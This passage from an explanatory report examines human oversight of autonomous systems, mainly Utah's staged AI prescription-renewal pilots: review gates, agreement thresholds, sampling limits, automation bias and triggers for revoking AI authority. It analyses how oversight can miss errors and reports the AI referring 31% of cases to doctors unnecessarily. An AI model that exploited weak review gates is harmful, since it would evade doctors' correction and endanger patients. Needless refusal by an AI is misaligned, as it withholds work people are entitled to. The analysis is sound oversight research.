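| Standing approval | A nurse sets acceptable pick-up times in advance, and 20 of the 25 ride changes fall within them | 40 minutes, minus the time spent setting them | A check on the patient's condition just before each change |
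| Sampling | The robots place the 15 orders, and the manager checks three afterwards | 24 minutes | The chance to stop a wrong order before it goes out |
| Narrower tasks | The robots no longer hand over medicines | 40 minutes | The robots' help with 20 doses, which take nurses 60 minutes to give |

Batching still has a person approve every order, but it saves the least time and makes approval fatigue more likely, because the manager sees 15 similar requests in a row. Standing approvals and sampling save more time by letting the robot act without anyone approving the individual case, so they are suitable only when staff can correct a mistake. This rules out medicine handovers.

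Giving up the handovers adds 20 minutes of work overall in this example. It may still be the right choice if nurses catch too few errors when they approve handovers.

Engineers can also remove a common reason that machines need human help. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but now account for about 6%, because its vehicles have become better at changing lanes and avoiding them. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how much the total fell.

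When many robots have the same problem, one command may be enough for all of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that an operator who can direct several robots with one command spends less time on each. If a lift broke down, a porter could tell every ward robot at once to use another. But a mistaken command would also reach every robot, so the porter should have an equally quick way to cancel it.

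A hospital that reduces the number of requests can use its supervisor's freed time to oversee more robots or to answer sooner. If it adds robots until the supervisor is 80% busy again, the mean wait for a two-minute request goes back to 8 minutes.

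## Widening authority in stages: Utah's AI prescribing pilots

An organisation can also start by having a person approve every action, then gradually relax the checks if the results are good. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. The state has published its agreement with one company, letters from a dispute over that agreement, and some early results. Together, these documents are the fullest public record of clinical authority being transferred to an AI system.

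Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree not to enforce certain state rules against a company while it tests a product. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first such agreement for prescriptions in January. Doctronic runs an AI health chatbot, and its program renews prescriptions, which licensing law normally reserves for clinicians. Legion Health later got permission to renew psychiatric medicines. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state added in October: one by Nolla Health for acne prescriptions, one by August AI for renewing long-term medicines, and one by Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercise plans.

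Federal law still applies to all five. The FDA had taken no position on Doctronic at the launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. In July, Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### What Doctronic's program may renew

The limits are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). (The title still says "draft", but the parties signed it in October 2025.) A renewal has five steps:

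1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name to the patient and reads the drug and dose.
3. The program looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
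5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI.

The AI may renew only the roughly 190 drugs on a list attached to the agreement. The list includes birth control and medicines for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

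A case goes to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. The trigger for a newer prescription requires comparing two records, so it is easier to check than the trigger for "clinical complexity", which depends on a threshold that the agreement mentions but doesn't define.

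When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, with the company's two founders among the authors. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent-care visits are mostly for new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription. The study therefore provides little evidence about renewals, which is a good reason to begin with a doctor approving each one.

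### Stages and gates

The agreement requires doctors to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review reports this stage as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after the prescription has gone out. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The difference matters because the drug list covers at least nine classes. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would require at least 2,250 approvals. With 250 patients in total, the first stage might include only one or two patients for a typical drug and none for many others. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so current practice may differ from the signed text.

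On Liu and Liu's scale, the first stage is A2, human-confirmed execution, and the other two are A3, bounded delegated action. Authority therefore passes to the AI at the 251st patient. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a rate that the company must reach before moving to the next stage.

Later agreements do set one. The Utah Department of Commerce's comparison of the first two pilots gives Legion's required rates, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the size of Nolla's stages.

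| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels, including for the first time |
| A doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
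| Sampling after that | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a finding that requires the AI to hand the patient over to a clinician. Legion's hard stops include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects. Nolla's requirement is sensible because it prevents a company from offsetting a dangerous miss with a high average.

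Nolla's AI has the broadest authority in one respect, because it can start a treatment, yet its required agreement rate is the lowest. The lower rate is reasonable if the main risks are redness and peeling, as the company says. Some disagreement is also harmless, since two good doctors might choose different creams for the same patient.

Reviewing a case afterwards is more useful the sooner it happens. If a doctor finds a bad renewal the next morning, the pharmacy may still have the tablets, and if not, the patient will have taken only a few. Nolla's second-stage reviews are weekly, so a patient could use an unsuitable cream for several days before the review. That delay is acceptable for a cream but would be too long for a blood thinner.

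### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in its first stage about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as open in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

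The first stage was still running at the end of September, although Doctronic had received 2,317 requests. The AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, and many patients renew several medicines, so those renewals may have come from fewer than 250 people. The state may also have prolonged the stage on purpose.

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and is probably also still in its first stage. August AI and Expect Fitness need the state's written approval before they reduce human oversight. The state's comparison lists Legion's targets but not its results.

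### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

The 97% agreement rate may be too high, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate. A fairer method would also send the second doctor some of the cases that the first had approved.

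Both doctors questioned the remaining 3% of renewals. If two doctors each questioned 9% of cases independently, both would question the same case less than 1% of the time. The higher figure suggests that some of these renewals had a real problem, unless the second doctor knew about the first one's doubts.

The choice of figure also determines whether Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% requirement, since the first doctor's figure is 91% and the other is 97%. Neither figure would meet Legion's requirement of more than 98%.

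In the other 28% of cases, the AI didn't recommend renewal and passed the patient to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Doctors thought the AI was right to do so in 69% of those cases and overcautious in 31%, so about 9% of all cases went to a doctor unnecessarily (0.28 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09). Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Each unnecessary referral avoided would usually save a doctor a few minutes, but a wrong approval can injure someone, so the company would need to show that the newly approved cases were safe.

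The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They have the relevant knowledge, but their employer benefits when they agree with its product. In June the state told Reason that it was exploring third-party auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). Fierce Healthcare later reported that the state had begun an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says ten volunteer clinicians are carrying out. When the state announced the October pilots, it also announced outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

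According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of records obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, both doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. Thirteen out of fewer than 600 would be more than 2%, close to the 3% reported in May, though the 13 may be from a different total. Doctors were still approving each renewal, so they presumably stopped these before a pharmacy filled them. In the second stage, the same renewals would have gone to the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them.

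### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the state had told them about the pilot only after it was running. They also argued that a clinician should use a renewal to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works, so renewals aren't clerical work. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could spend years on the wrong treatment.

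The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a meeting in March that he feared nobody would act until patients had died, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the program was already operating safely at the standard of care. They added that the AI would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next stage, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board could not stop the pilot because its role is advisory.

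The reply addresses the first stage, but the board was also worried about the later ones. The reply also depends on the reviewing doctors catching the AI's mistakes. As far as the published results show, nobody had planted errors to test whether they do. Officials said several medical professionals had vetted the pilot beforehand and suggested many changes. KUER noted that the letter didn't include the professionals' overall conclusions.

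Outside opinion is divided too. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the safeguards as meaningful. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed playbook for regulators, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Nolla met the board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

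### Missing records, riskier drugs and liability

Two weeks after refusing the suspension, the state proposed its own changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) begins with the patient information the AI lacks. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or doctors' notes. If a specialist told a patient last week to stop taking a drug, the old prescription may still look active.

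The office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or hold a free video appointment before renewing a prescription, require the company to recommend one of these and record why any patient declined, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the second option, reasoning that a strict requirement would add little safety, that ordinary renewals often rest on similarly limited information, and that the pilot would produce useful data. It also noted that an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that a strict requirement could exclude the people likely to benefit most.

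The office pointed out that a covering doctor may work through a queue of ordinary renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency supply using only the pharmacy's records. This is a fair comparison, since the alternative to an AI renewal may be a hurried human one or no medicine at all. But the office concedes that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's program handles.

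The office argues less convincingly that a strict requirement would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, and the same memorandum describes a kidney test as relevant to that drug. The memorandum also proposes requiring blood tests for other drugs on the list.

It proposes the following changes for the riskier drugs:

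| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs, and pass any "yes" to a doctor; first renewal for 30 days only; current blood tests on file; a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every three months |
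| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These rules are better than a single rule for the whole list because they match the amount of checking to the harm a drug could cause. HealthDay reports that Utah has dropped two drugs from the list.

The memorandum also criticises Doctronic's terms of service. These said that the company couldn't be liable for malpractice, denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient's fees would exceed $200 only after more than 50 renewals in six months. The office wanted the company to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for claims about renewals. It argued that the company was now exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice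 claims.

The state's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But according to Nonalgorithmic, a JAMA Internal Medicine article in August still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Such terms weaken the right to sue because patients must pursue claims alone and can recover only a limited amount.

### What the gates can prove

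Suppose doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 renewals. If each renewal has a chance p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still plausible after n renewals without a serious error. That is 1.2% for 250 renewals and 0.24% for 1,250, the total for Doctronic's first two stages if each patient renews once.

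An error rate of 0.24% would mean about one serious error in every 400 renewals, or 24 a month for a service that issued 10,000 renewals a month.

These limits also assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.4% even after 250 renewals with no errors found. The limits also apply to the average renewal, so a clean record made up mostly of allergy tablets and vitamin D is little evidence about errors with blood thinners.

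An inadequate system can also reach a required agreement rate by chance. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, while one with a true rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine. The second test, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, would almost certainly stop the 97% system, but only after about 30 disputed prescriptions had gone to pharmacies.

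Nolla's first gate is less precise because it has fewer cases. A score of 95 out of 100 is consistent with a true agreement rate between about 89% and 98%.

Meeting the requirement of no missed hard stops may prove even less. If only five of the first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger one, and the AI catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. A company could fix this cheaply by adding simulated patients. For example, a tester could mention a pregnancy in 200 different ways, each time halfway through an unrelated answer. The company would still need real patients to learn how people describe their own conditions.

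Sampling is weakest at finding rare errors. If a month's renewals include five bad ones and doctors check a random 10%, they have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of checking at least one of the five. With a 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement also allows, the chance falls to 23%. Doctors would have to check about 45% of renewals to raise it to 95%.

The company could do better with the same effort by checking every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of vitamin D. It could also search its logs for similar cases whenever it found a bad renewal in a sample. If the cause was a misread label, other patients with that kind of label may have the same problem.

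### Why agreement is not safety

All these calculations treat a doctor's disagreement as a sign of error. But the doctor and the AI can agree and both be wrong, especially when they have the same information. Utah's results counted a renewal as appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered", in Fierce Healthcare's words. Nonalgorithmic quotes the JAMA Internal Medicine article: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, if a patient's kidneys have started to fail and neither the doctor nor the AI has seen the blood test, both will approve a dose that is now too high.

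Agreement may also be higher when doctors read the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, because automation bias can sway them toward it. Blinded reviews, in which doctors decide without seeing the recommendation, would avoid this, preferably with access to the patient's full record.

High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests should be renewed. If that were true of 985 of every 1,000 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 98.5% of the time. It would pass Legion's first gate on average but miss all 15 requests that should not be renewed. The share of those 15 that the AI catches is a more useful measure. An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a heart drug or an antacid.

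The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, with ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The same update, written about three months after the launch, reports no serious safety incidents. However, it says that outside testers found weaknesses someone could deliberately exploit, and that the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

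A lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety in this pilot because few people can notice harm if it occurs. A patient who becomes ill will probably see their own doctor, who may not know about the renewal. Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where connected record systems can find it. The agreement requires the company to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and exempts it from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient.

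The state could get better evidence by comparing patients who renew through Doctronic with similar patients who renew through a clinic, and counting hospital visits, abnormal blood tests and missed doses in the six months after renewal. The count should include missed doses because the pilot is meant to reduce them. Even somewhat less careful renewals could leave patients better off if many would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

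### When to take authority back

Either Doctronic or the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for a plan, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. But the agreement doesn't name an error rate or an event that would trigger these powers, so an official who wanted to suspend the AI would have to argue for it against the company and patients who liked the service.

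Writing the triggers beforehand avoids much of that argument. The table lists suggested triggers, with invented numbers, for a prescribing AI in its final stage, when doctors check a monthly sample.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A renewal may have contributed to a serious injury | A doctor approves every renewal of that drug until someone outside the company has investigated |
| The AI misses a hard stop | A doctor approves every renewal that depends on the same question |
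| Doctors dispute four or more of 100 sampled renewals | A doctor approves all renewals until the company finds the cause |
| The prescription database is unavailable | The AI renews nothing by itself until the connection returns |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Recent samples don't count as evidence for keeping or widening authority |
| The company changes the model, its instructions or its thresholds | The affected drugs return to an earlier stage |

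The trigger of four disputes is a compromise between detecting problems early and avoiding false alarms. If 1% of renewals are usually disputed, a monthly sample of 100 will contain four or more disputes by chance about once every four and a half years. If the rate rises to 5%, the sample has a 74% chance of reaching four disputes in the first month and a 93% chance of doing so within two months. A trigger of two disputes would detect the rise sooner but cause a false alarm about every four months.

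In most of these cases, the response is to go back to having a doctor approve each prescription before it is issued, not to shut the service down. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner because the state has suspended a program could have a stroke. Doctronic therefore needs enough doctors on call to take over, even in months when the AI handles nearly all the work.

Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to the company's guidelines and safety settings and for the use of clinical outcomes in training the AI, but it doesn't require the reviews to be repeated afterwards (last row of the table). Once the model changes, the first 250 reviews were of a version no longer in use. Tuning the system to refer fewer patients is also an update, and it changes the decisions the reviews were meant to test.

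Not every update needs the full process. The company could first run the new version on past cases and have doctors look at every decision that changed. That would catch many problems within a day, but it would miss some because a new version may ask different questions and get different answers. The company should also test it with simulated patients who have hard stops. After a major change, such as a new model, doctors should approve another batch of real renewals before they are issued. If each took five minutes, 250 renewals would take a doctor about 21 hours.

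The hypothetical hospital could use similar stages for its ward robots' ride changes. At 25 changes a day, nurses would approve the first 250 beforehand, over ten days, and review the next 1,000 afterwards, over another 40. They would have to do each of those reviews within minutes of the change, while the transport company could still restore the old booking. The stages wouldn't work for handing over medicines, which nobody can undo after a review. The robot would still have to ask before each handover, however many had gone well.
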